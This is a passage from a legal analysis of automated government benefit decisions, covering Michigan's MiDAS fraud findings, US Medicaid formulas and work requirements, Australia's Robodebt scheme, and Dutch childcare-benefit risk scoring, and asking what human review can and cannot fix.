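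Discrimination law could apply to the model itself if most seasonal workers in the area belong to one ethnic group. Under the theory of disparate impact, a neutral rule is unlawful if it harms a protected group much more than others without a good enough business reason. In April 2024 several agencies warned in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that automated systems can discriminate by picking up correlations with protected groups. Federal enforcement has since weakened. By June 2026 the CFPB had rolled back its fair lending rule (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*), and in August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). A private borrower would find such a case very hard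 to build, because one refusal letter doesn't show how the model treats other applicants.

A right to human review would give the farm worker somebody to talk to. A reviewer could see that the four jobs followed the harvest and the income was steady, and approve the loan. But the lender would keep rejecting other seasonal workers, including those who never asked for a review, until it changed the model.

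## Unemployment and Medicaid benefits in the United States

Since 1970, people in the United States whose welfare payments a state wants to stop have had the right to put their case to a person, a right that refused borrowers do not generally have. The Constitution forbids states to take people's property without "due process of law", and the Supreme Court treats a benefit that someone qualifies for by statute as property. Due process usually means notice and a hearing. The rule is older than automated benefits offices, so courts have had to work out what it requires when a state uses software to stop a payment or demand repayment.

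### A hearing before or after

New York used to cut off welfare first and offer a full hearing afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court required a hearing before payments stop. The recipient must get timely notice with detailed reasons, and a chance to argue in person and confront adverse witnesses. The decision maker must give reasons, point to the evidence and be impartial, which rules out anyone who took part in the decision under review. The Court worried that people wrongly taken off welfare would have nothing to live on while they waited.

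A hearing like this is meaningful human involvement by any definition, but the state has to hold one only if the recipient asks. Unless another rule requires human review, someone who never reads the letter can lose the benefit without anyone having looked at the case.

Six years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the justices declined to extend the rule to Social Security disability payments. They set out three factors for deciding how much process is due:

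1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result, and the probable value of additional safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

For disability payments, later review was enough. Recipients who won at the hearing got full back payment, people did not have to be poor to qualify, and most cases depended on doctors' written reports.

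Suppose a state's software stops a woman's unemployment benefit because a payroll clerk mistyped a digit and entered her Social Security number in an employer's file. Her interest is strong, because back payment in four months will not pay this month's rent. The risk of error depends on how often the software is wrong in ordinary cases, which the state can measure by checking a random sample of, say, 500 terminations. If five were wrong, a further safeguard would add little. If 200 were wrong and a phone call to the employer would have caught most of them, requiring the call would prevent many wrongful terminations. At $20 a call, checking 10,000 terminations a year would cost $200,000, plus whatever the state pays to ineligible people in the meantime.

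None of the three factors depends on whether a person or a program made the decision. A very accurate program could pass the test with no human review before the payment stops, and an office whose staff decide cases carelessly could fail it.

### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan came out of the 2008 recession owing the federal government $3.8 billion for unemployment benefits, and its auditor thought the state might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, writes that the state bought the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) because of these pressures. MiDAS went live in October 2013, and until August 2015 it could take a case from first suspicion to seized wages without any employee's involvement.

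A case began when a former employer objected to a claim or when MiDAS found a mismatch between a person's benefits and the wages employers had reported. The system created some of these mismatches itself by spreading a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks in that quarter, much as Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged annual income. MiDAS searched back six years, so many of the people it flagged had long since returned to work.

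MiDAS then sent a questionnaire. The dissenting judge in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 Sixth Circuit appeal, reproduced the form, which did not contain the word "fraud". The first question was whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information. MiDAS ignored the answer "No". The second was why the claimant had believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight options. Choosing "I needed the money", or saying that somebody else had filed or certified the claim, led to a finding of fraud. Four other options, such as misunderstanding how to report earnings, led to a demand for repayment without a fraud finding. Only "Other" took the case out of the automated process. Claimants could add a written explanation, but it made no difference unless they had ticked "Other".

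MiDAS also found claimants guilty of fraud if they did not answer in time. They had ten days to respond online or 14 on paper, according to the December 2020 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The federal Department of Labor found that most of the automated fraud findings resulted from claimants not responding. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess. An unanswered letter is very weak evidence of intent, particularly if the state mailed it to an address the person left three years earlier.

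The agency sent its decision in three letters, two of which had the same title and form number but different contents. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, the state could take the money from tax refunds and then from wages. The penalty could reach four times the benefits, with interest of 1% a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered her questionnaire, owed $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380.

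State auditors found that the agency left more than 90% of calls to the number on the letters unanswered. Claimants who appealed reached a human judge, but the dissent describes hearings where nobody had the agency's file, so claimants did not know which accusation to answer. Carr reports that people lost homes and cars, and that some were still failing credit checks years later.

The state's fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). This income probably did not encourage the agency to look for mistakes.

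### The error rates, with and without staff

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that it was wrong 93% of the time, comes from a partial review. Bridge Michigan reports that Congressman Sander Levin released the underlying numbers in December 2016. The agency had re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 computer findings and confirmed fraud in 1,462 of those reviewed, or just under 7%.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports on a larger review, finished the following summer, of 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases that the computer had resolved by itself and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then passed to an investigator. The 85% is the better estimate for fully automated findings because this review covers many more of them than the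 earlier one.

Neither figure means that all these people were entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, residents had received benefits they should not have had but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still owe the benefits, though not the penalty.

The drop from 85% to 44% may be evidence for human review, but the two groups of cases could have differed from the start. Even 44% is a terrible result for fraud findings that involved an investigator. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps to explain it. In 72% of the reversals among staff-involved cases, the original finding had relied on averaged wages, a method the Department of Labor later disallowed. In another 15%, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something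 new.

The district court found that employees used the same "logic trees" as the MiDAS software, and these required a finding of fraud if the claimant had not replied. Staff who applied the agency's rules faithfully therefore made the same mistake as the software. They may have read the file, but the rule left them nothing to decide. The review was token by design, so better training would not have fixed it, but phoning people did help.

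CSG Government Solutions, the consultants who advised the state, had proposed a better process, in which MiDAS would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it. But their plan would have discouraged examiners from overriding the system, because they needed a manager's approval to disagree with it but not to agree. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination".

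#### The word "batch"

MiDAS kept the kind of record that the Amsterdam appeal court found missing in Uber's case. It labeled each change in a file's status with either an employee's name or the word "batch", which meant that the software had made the change.

The claimants sued two software and consulting companies, which argued that people had decided most of these cases. The agency's witness said an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk. But the log showed "batch" beside the decisive steps, which took place within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

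Michelle Davison's file, unlike Mendyk's, had employees' names beside almost every entry. The agency had sent her questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived. Nobody sent it again when she updated her address, and a few weeks later the agency found that she had committed fraud. She said she learned of this when the government intercepted her tax refund. In 2017 she filed a late appeal and won. A log can be used to prove that no person took part in a decision, as in Mendyk's case, but employees' names in it are little evidence of the quality of their review.

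### What the Michigan lawsuits achieved

The clearest requirement for a human decision came from federal officials rather than a court. According to a later ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a Department of Labor administrator told Michigan in September 2015 that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system" and that the state had to investigate fully and let the claimant rebut the allegations before making one. Sharon Moffett-Massey, the director of Michigan's unemployment agency, replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal rules. By then the agency had turned off automated fraud findings.

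Michigan then wrote the requirement into state law. MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* summarises the bill as banning sanctions for a "computer identified discrepancy" unless an agency employee has examined evidence of a wilful or intentional violation. This is more precise than Article 22 because it specifies what the person must examine. If the file contains only an unanswered questionnaire, the employee has no evidence of intent to examine.

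The first lawsuit to end, *Zynda v. Arwood*, produced a similar remedy for old cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a federal judge approved a settlement in January 2017 requiring the state to stop collection unless staff had "individually reviewed" a finding and confirmed it with a new notice.

*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action for compensation in the state courts, reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In April 2019 the court held that the claim had been filed in time, but only for people whose money the state had taken recently enough. In July 2022 it ruled four to three that people can claim damages from the state for a breach of their constitutional rights if the law gives them no other adequate remedy, as Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) explains. Three months later the state agreed to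 pay $20 million. A judge gave the settlement final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

About 3,000 people shared that money, an average of about $6,700 each before any deductions. MiDAS had wrongly accused about 40,000 people. Many of the others had got their own money back through the agency's review, but they received no compensation for bankruptcies or lost houses.

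*Cahoo*, the federal case, went worse for the claimants. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let their due process claim proceed on the basis that MiDAS had cut off benefits without notice or a hearing. But the evidence later showed that none of the four remaining claimants had been drawing benefits when MiDAS accused them. The state had first taken their money months or years after the letters, and they could have appealed in between. The judge also refused to let the case continue as a class action. In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled two to one that Moffett-Massey and another supervisor, Stephen Geskey, were immune from the suit because no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. The majority thought *Goldberg* did not obviously cover a demand to repay old benefits. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

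The majority wrote that it made no sense to let a program like MiDAS make findings about somebody's intent. But it would have ruled the same way if employees had handled every step: "Technology has nothing to do with it". The dissenting judge thought that the harm was complete once the agency had declared people guilty and set the penalty, and that the questionnaire was therefore the only safeguard beforehand.

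The dissent better describes what happened to people. A right to appeal is not much protection for someone who doesn't know about the accusation, and these four said they had not received the letters or had not realised what they were. The majority responded more narrowly that nobody had presented evidence linking these two supervisors to the delivery failures. The ruling therefore decides who was liable for damages but leaves open whether the forms were constitutional.

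Michigan has since changed parts of the procedure that had failed. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act* (1936), as it stood before a July 2026 amendment, allowed up to three years to reopen a fraud finding for good cause. It also required the agency to check other government records for a newer address before sending a finding. The agency was still sued over repayment demands during the pandemic, and its *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2025) announced a $55 million settlement affecting more than 23,000 workers.

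### Formulas for hours of care

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, also pays for carers who help disabled people at home. States run it under federal rules, which require hearings that meet the standards of *Goldberg v. Kelly*. The disputes here are more about how much care people get than about whether they qualify.

In Arkansas, nurses used to visit people at home and decide how many hours of help they needed. From 2016, nurses still visited and filled in an assessment, but a formula used the answers to place each person in one of 23 groups, which determined the hours. Nurses could no longer raise the number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. It later emerged that the software had not accounted for cerebral palsy correctly. A nurse with the power to override the formula might have noticed the error on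 the first such visit.

Seven people sued in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A state judge temporarily stopped Arkansas from using the formula on them, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. In May 2018 the trial judge struck down the rule because the state had adopted it without proper public notice. The plaintiffs won completely, but on a ground unrelated to human judgment. Arkansas could still adopt another formula if it followed the procedure, and it moved to a new assessment system.

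Idaho used a formula to set the annual budget for each adult with a developmental disability. When budgets fell sharply, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, as SCHUFA did with its score. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge ruled in March 2016 that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated due process. The state had built it from a small set of old records after throwing out most of the data as incomplete or faulty.

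The judge required the state to correct the tool and test it regularly, to explain to people how it had calculated their budgets, and to make sure anyone unable to manage an appeal alone had someone to help. He did not require a person to set each budget. Of the three states' cases, this one dealt most directly with the quality of the formula, and regular testing will help people who never appeal.

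*How Automated Benefits Determinations Violate Disabled People's Constitutional Due Process Rights* (2021), by the disability rights organisation DREDF, describes a similar dispute in Michigan, where five people with developmental disabilities challenged a county's new method of calculating care budgets. In late 2020 the Sixth Circuit refused to end the case before trial.

### Tennessee's eligibility system

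Tennessee's problem was more like Michigan's. In 2019 its Medicaid programme, TennCare, began using a system built by the consultancy Deloitte to decide who qualified. People can qualify for Medicaid in many ways, such as through pregnancy, disability or having once received another benefit. Someone who stops qualifying in one way keeps their coverage if they still qualify in another, so the system had to check them all.

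In August 2024, after a trial in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, federal judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, had violated Medicaid law, disability discrimination law and the constitutional guarantee of due process. It had ended people's coverage without properly considering every category of eligibility, sent notices that did not adequately explain why, and denied some people a fair hearing. Crenshaw wrote that getting a benefit one is entitled to should not take "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering".

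The ruling treats notice, reasons and hearings as parts of one process. People who get no clear reason have to guess what to put in their appeal, as with a refused loan. The court required the state to apply the eligibility rules correctly and to let people contest the result. As in Arkansas and Idaho, it did not hold that a person must decide each case.

### The check on Medicaid work requirements

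The next large test will be the Medicaid work requirements in the budget law that Congress passed in July 2025. By 1 January 2027, states must impose them on most adults who qualify through the expansion of Medicaid, unless the federal government grants a state more time. Adults aged 19 to 64 must show 80 hours a month of work, study, community service or a similar activity, or earn an equivalent amount. The law exempts several groups, including parents of children aged 13 or younger and people who are "medically frail".

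States must first try to confirm compliance from data they already have, such as payroll records, without asking the person for information. If the records show enough work, the person keeps coverage and probably never notices the check. This step is fairly safe to automate because a match can only help the person keep coverage.

If the data don't show whether someone meets the requirement or is exempt, the state must send a notice and allow 30 days for a reply, during which coverage continues. Anyone who then shows neither will lose coverage, but the state must first consider whether they qualify for Medicaid in some other way. It must also give them written notice and the chance of a fair hearing. Under the general Medicaid rules, the hearing officer must not have taken part in the original decision, and people who ask for a hearing before their coverage is due to end normally keep it until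 the hearing is decided.

The statute does not expressly require an official to examine a case before the state ends someone's coverage. It guarantees human review only at a hearing, which the recipient must request. Recipients who do not respond will therefore lose coverage, much as people in Michigan who did not respond were found to have committed fraud, although recipients have longer to answer and face no penalty of four times the benefit. When Arkansas tried a work requirement in 2018, about 18,000 people lost coverage within months, before a federal judge stopped it. Many had probably worked enough or qualified for an exemption but had not managed to report it.

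A self-employed cleaner who works 25 hours a week may not appear in payroll data. If the notice goes to an old address, nobody will learn about those hours until the cleaner tries to see a doctor. Congress did not require caseworkers to phone people before ending their coverage, although a five-minute call could reveal the hours.

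## Robodebt in Australia

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government claimed welfare debts from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis. Its system, known as Robodebt, spread people's earnings evenly over time, as MiDAS did in Michigan, but affected about ten times as many people. The legal fault lay in this averaging, which would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had done it by hand. Australians often blame the scandal instead on the removal of staff from the process.

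### From payslips to averages

Australian unemployment and student benefits fall as a recipient's fortnightly earnings rise, so recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, the government's benefits service. Centrelink had long compared these reports with tax records, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to look at the file. Staff examined about 20,000 files a year, choosing those where an overpayment seemed most likely. A compliance officer looked for missing facts, for example in payslips, before deciding whether the recipient owed money.

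In 2015 the government adopted budget measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Centrelink ran a pilot that year and moved the process online in 2016. The aim was to raise as many cases in a week as the department had usually raised in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. Staff could not collect payslips at that pace, so the new process left collecting them to recipients.

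The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes how Robodebt worked. Software spread the income in a person's tax record evenly across the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update the figures by a deadline. If the person sent nothing, or not enough, the system treated the average as their real income and demanded repayment. Centrelink could then take the money from a tax refund or a bank account. In the online phase there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts or notifying people of them, according to the official inquiry's report as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

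### A debt made by division

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. Her job ends and she claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. To keep the sums simple, say her benefit is A$500 a fortnight. She can earn A$100 a fortnight before losing any of it (the free area), and each further dollar costs her 50 cents of benefit (the taper). Averaging over the whole year gives:

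- income per fortnight: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000
- supposed overpayment per fortnight: (A$1,000 − A$100) × 50% = A$450
- total debt: A$450 × 13 = A$5,850

She owes nothing. Her tax record and every report she made to Centrelink are correct to the dollar. The alleged debt comes entirely from assuming that she earned the money at a constant rate.

The size of the error depends on how uneven the work was. If she had earned the same A$26,000 over 20 fortnights and claimed benefit for the other six, the false debt would be A$2,700. If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, the average would be right. Peter Whiteford, an expert for the inquiry, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that it is particularly unrealistic to assume students have steady earnings, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

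To clear herself, the woman has to show what she earned in each fortnight, possibly several years ago. Her old employer may have closed, and she may have changed banks. Centrelink had legal powers to get the records from employers and banks, but under Robodebt it could claim the debt without using those powers. Whoever claims a debt normally has to prove it, but under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove it, and not responding counted against them.

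### The Amato case and the settlements

Deanna Amato lost her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87 before she knew Centrelink had recorded a debt against her. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, describes in its *Explainer* (2019) how Centrelink had sent eight letters to an old address, which she had no duty to update because she no longer received benefits. Centrelink had averaged her income for 2011–12, put her debt at A$2,754 and imposed a 10% penalty. It asked her former employer and her bank for records only after she sued, and then found that she had been overpaid by A$1.48.

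On 25 November 2019 the government conceded that the averaging, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful. Two days later the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to. Centrelink's conclusion that she owed a debt was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", as quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* (2019). Her lawyers had also argued that Centrelink could not lawfully make recipients disprove a debt. The government's concessions did not include that point, but giving up averaging had much the same effect, because a recipient's failure to answer a letter is not evidence of what they earned.

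The government withdrew A$1.763 billion in debts and promised to refund the A$751 million it had collected from about 381,000 people. In June 2021 the Federal Court of Australia approved a class settlement of a further A$112 million for about 394,000 people, an average of less than A$300 each. InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) puts the earlier payout at more than A$1.8 billion, but over half of that seems to be debts the government cancelled before anyone had paid them.

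In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Legal and administrative costs could bring the total to A$548.5 million. Most people from whom the government collected money under an averaged debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Others can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Those with larger claims can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. The first individually assessed payments should arrive in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

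### What the Royal Commission found

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, made the larger settlement possible. It reported in July 2023, and Commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry made thousands of documents public, and the claimants used them to allege that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Because of the settlement, no court will try this allegation in the class action.

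Officials had warned about income averaging before the scheme began. In November 2014, David Mason of the Department of Social Services wrote that the method "does not accord with legislation", as The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts. The department's lawyers had similar concerns. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging, and the royal commission found that the proposal falsely claimed the way of assessing income would not change.

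Robodebt also failed to save money. The Commission put its net cost to the government at A$565 million, according to *Robodebt*, a page by the Greens, an Australian political party.

### Would a reviewer have helped?

In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun summed up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". Whether that would have helped depends on what the human's job would have been.

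Reviewing every case would not have made Robodebt lawful if Centrelink had required reviewers to use the average whenever a recipient did not reply. In the woman's case, the tax record was accurate, the deadline had passed and the division was right, so even a well-trained reviewer who read every page would have confirmed the debt of A$5,850. The power to override the software would have helped only if it included the power to reject averaging itself, and the scheme had already gone ahead despite the doubts of government lawyers.

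The court's 2021 declarations support this view. Under them, a debt is invalid if Centrelink relied only on averaged tax data and had no other evidence of steady earnings, whether software or a person did the averaging. Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, lists a "Manual Intervention Process" as the first version of the scheme, so staff probably handled some of these debts themselves, and the declarations make no exception for those debts.

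About 202,000 people in the class action got no money from the 2021 settlement, mostly because Centrelink had calculated their debts from payslips or bank statements they had provided. Many of them had received the same automated letters as everyone else, but the judge thought their claims would probably fail because, in his view, automating the letters did not make an accurate debt unlawful.

Some recipients reached a reviewer who could reject the method. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reconsidered benefit decisions, had ruled against averaging about 29 times, but each ruling settled only that person's case. The government neither changed the system nor appealed to a court that could have decided the question for everyone, and Robodebt continued for another two and a half years. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended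 that important rulings of this kind go to senior officials and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

Sun's summary is still partly right, because the Commission regarded the removal of human intervention as a key factor in the harm. Under the old process, an officer who obtained Amato's pay records would have found a debt of A$1.48, as Centrelink eventually did. Staff also limited the scale of any mistake, since at 20,000 files a year they would have needed more than 21 years to review the files of 433,000 people. But both benefits come from having someone investigate before Centrelink raises a debt, so a person who only approved the software's averages would have provided neither.

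### Can a computer make a decision?

Many rights of appeal in Australian law apply to a "decision", and it is uncertain whether a computer can make one.

The leading case is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million in tax, including A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter that the official did not read before it went out. According to the letter, the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest. Pintarich borrowed from a bank and paid on time. The tax office later said it had not yet decided about the interest, and in 2016 it cancelled only part of it.

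Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They agreed that the letter naturally read as a final settlement, but held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The official had never considered whether to cancel the interest, so the tax office had no decision to reverse. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare.

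Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when computers make decisions in bulk, and that agencies should not be able to disown letters by citing what their staff had privately thought. This is the better approach for anyone who has to rely on an official letter, and it would be odd if an agency could escape a promise because nobody had read it. The High Court did not take up the case, and Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* warned that the tax office could now use the same argument about other automated letters.

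The reasoning could be even worse for an Australian refused a benefit by a computer. If a decision requires a human mind, that person might have no decision to challenge, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR gives people rights when no human took part. However, the majority said that its definition might not suit every issue, and *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, argues for a flexible reading of "decision" in the main federal statute on judicial review.

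Parliament can avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as an official's decision. Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, and section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 does the same for benefits. Such a clause gives the person a decision to appeal and an official answerable for it, but it does not make the computer's rule lawful. A statute can let software decide who owes a debt and still require it to use fortnightly income.

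Government drafters now advise that a system needs express legislative authority to make administrative decisions (OPC, *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making*, 2026). Senate committees also check whether a bill would let software make discretionary decisions, such as whether someone has made "reasonable efforts" (OPC, *Automated decision making*, 2025).

### Reform by December 2026

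The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit automated decisions. It wanted agencies that automate decisions to provide a clear path to review, a plain explanation of the process, and public access to the business rules and algorithms. Publishing the rules might have done more to stop Robodebt than any number of reviewers, because a welfare lawyer who saw the averaging formula could have objected to it before the government sent any letters.

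Australia still has no general law of this kind, but Parliament has added a narrower duty to the Privacy Act. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must include key details about the use of automated decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). This should help people find out that a computer was involved, but a privacy policy will not explain an individual debt.

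The Attorney-General's Department finished a public consultation on a wider framework for automated decision-making (ADM) in January 2025. Eighteen months later the government tasked the Attorney-General with developing one, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) says the bill would ban unlawful automation, generally prevent computers from making discretionary judgements, and require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions. The bill would also let people override a computer's decision. The government is unlikely to support the bill while working on its own plan, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined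 health care* (2026).

Chaney's concern about overrides comes from newer tools that help determine support for older and disabled people. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), a reviewer, even at the tribunal, can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If that is right, a reviewer who thinks the formula is wrong for someone cannot override it.

The government planned to resume some of its harshest automated penalties for benefit recipients in late October 2026, more than two years after it began suspending them because of IT errors and failures to implement social security policy. The employment department promised IT changes and better guidance and training. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that welfare advocates saw no proof that the department had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

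## Dutch childcare benefits and risk selection

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration, the Belastingdienst, wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and made some of them repay thousands of euros, even though officials read the files that a computer had picked out. For risk selection, a model scored applications and helped choose which parents officials would check. Unlike Robodebt's software, it did not calculate debts, and the officials who received its results were supposed to find out the facts.

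### From score to official

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The benefits office, then part of the tax administration, paid parents in advance and checked their claims later, which left the scheme open to abuse. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how political pressure shifted the office towards fighting fraud from 2011. The pressure grew after a gang registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

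The office began using its risk classification model, which Deloitte had developed, in 2013. A self-learning algorithm used dozens of indicators, such as the number of children, to estimate how likely an application was to contain a mistake. From March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The office added it because of what officials had found in earlier checks.

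Earlier checks can give a misleading picture of risk. If officials check 1,000 foreign applicants and 100 Dutch ones, and a tenth of each group has made a mistake, they will find 100 foreign cases and ten Dutch ones. Anyone who looks at these cases without considering how many people were checked will wrongly conclude that foreign applicants are more likely to make mistakes.

A team manually examined applications with high scores. Its officials knew that an application was high-risk but not why the model had selected it, according to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), which draws on a 2023 investigation by the consultancy PwC. The officials told PwC that they had followed their instructions to request evidence, and that they may have searched parents' documents extra carefully for the risk to confirm the score.

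If the model flagged a single mother partly because her nursery was 40 kilometres from her home, an official who knew this could ask about the distance, learn that the nursery was next to her workplace, and close the file. Without that reason, the official would know only that she was "high-risk" and would have to look for a problem everywhere. Parents had to supply annual statements, records of childcare hours and proof of payment, sometimes for several years, and an official who expected to find something wrong in so many documents probably would.

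The officials examined the files, so their review was not token. It also differed slightly from the usual automation bias, because they had an output without reasons and looked for evidence to support it.

The model disproportionately flagged city residents, people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000. It also tended to flag parents who had several children in childcare, used many hours of it or lived far from the nursery. These families may have had more complicated claims, but many would also have found it hard to repay a large sum.

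Amsterdam later tried to give its reviewers more help. In a 2023 pilot, an algorithm scored 1,582 welfare applications and marked 408 for investigation. Staff then answered a checklist of six questions, including whether the three most important data points clearly suggested that something was wrong, before deciding whether to pass the case to an enforcement specialist. The algorithm was better than the manual process at identifying cases worth investigating, but the city dropped it because it could not rule out bias with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever do that, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable.

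### Repayment rules and fraud lists

Much of the harm came from what the tax administration did after a check, and the model did not determine that. Officials interpreted the benefit rules too strictly and demanded large repayments. As early as 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the administration's approach as disproportionately harsh. Even a family picked at random could have ended up with a crippling debt under the same rules.

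The tax administration also kept a fraud register, the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening* (FSV). People with benefit debts could normally ask for a payment plan, but the office refused this to people on the register who were labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence. Half of the people on the register were also on a watch list, so officials examined every new application or change from them, often for years. A high score or other signals could bring in the fraud team, which could add someone to the register. PwC could not establish how often the score led to registration.

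Scores also helped select 139 people for inquiries into organised fraud, though PwC could not find out whether anyone lost benefits as a result. In joint projects with other agencies, the benefits office put forward 561 suspicious addresses, 56 of them solely because of the score.

Those 56 addresses are the clearest evidence that selection by the model was sometimes fully automated. For most families, the records are too poor to show what difference the score made. The government maintains that staff always decided on the benefit itself. Çapkurt replies that this does not settle whether Article 22 applied, because staff may have relied heavily on the score, and nobody can now establish whether they did.

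### The nationality findings and fines

In April 2017 the AP, the Dutch data protection authority, received a tip about the tax administration's use of nationality. That July the tax administration told the AP that nationality played no part in selecting applicants for extra checks. Nearly two years later the director of the benefits office admitted that the tax administration's answers had been partly wrong and partly incomplete.

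In July 2020 the AP found three violations, for which it imposed fines totalling €2.75 million in November 2021 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it did not need, used nationality as an indicator in the model, and also used it in searches for organised fraud. The AP considered the last two discriminatory because the office had no objective justification for treating people differently. The finance minister accepted the findings.

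According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), the responsible ministers acknowledged in 2022 that there had been institutional racism, because their services had treated nationality as a fraud risk and a reason for extra checks.

The AP also set out to investigate possible breaches of Article 22, but it based the fines on the GDPR's general requirements of lawfulness and fairness. Better human review would therefore not have prevented the fines. Using nationality in the model was unlawful even if the official who reviewed the file was fair, because a non-Dutch applicant was already more likely to be checked than a Dutch neighbour with the same claim.

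### Does risk selection need its own statute?

Dutch law lets public bodies take some decisions entirely by computer, such as awarding child benefit, but this general exception to Article 22 does not cover decisions based on profiling. Parliament wanted a specific statute for those, and by April 2025 no sector had one. The lack of such statutes mattered little until the SCHUFA ruling, under which a score can itself be a decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. In March 2024 the government's lawyers advised that using a profile to select someone for an extra check was probably a solely automated decision with significant effects, which would mean that public bodies across the country were breaking the law.

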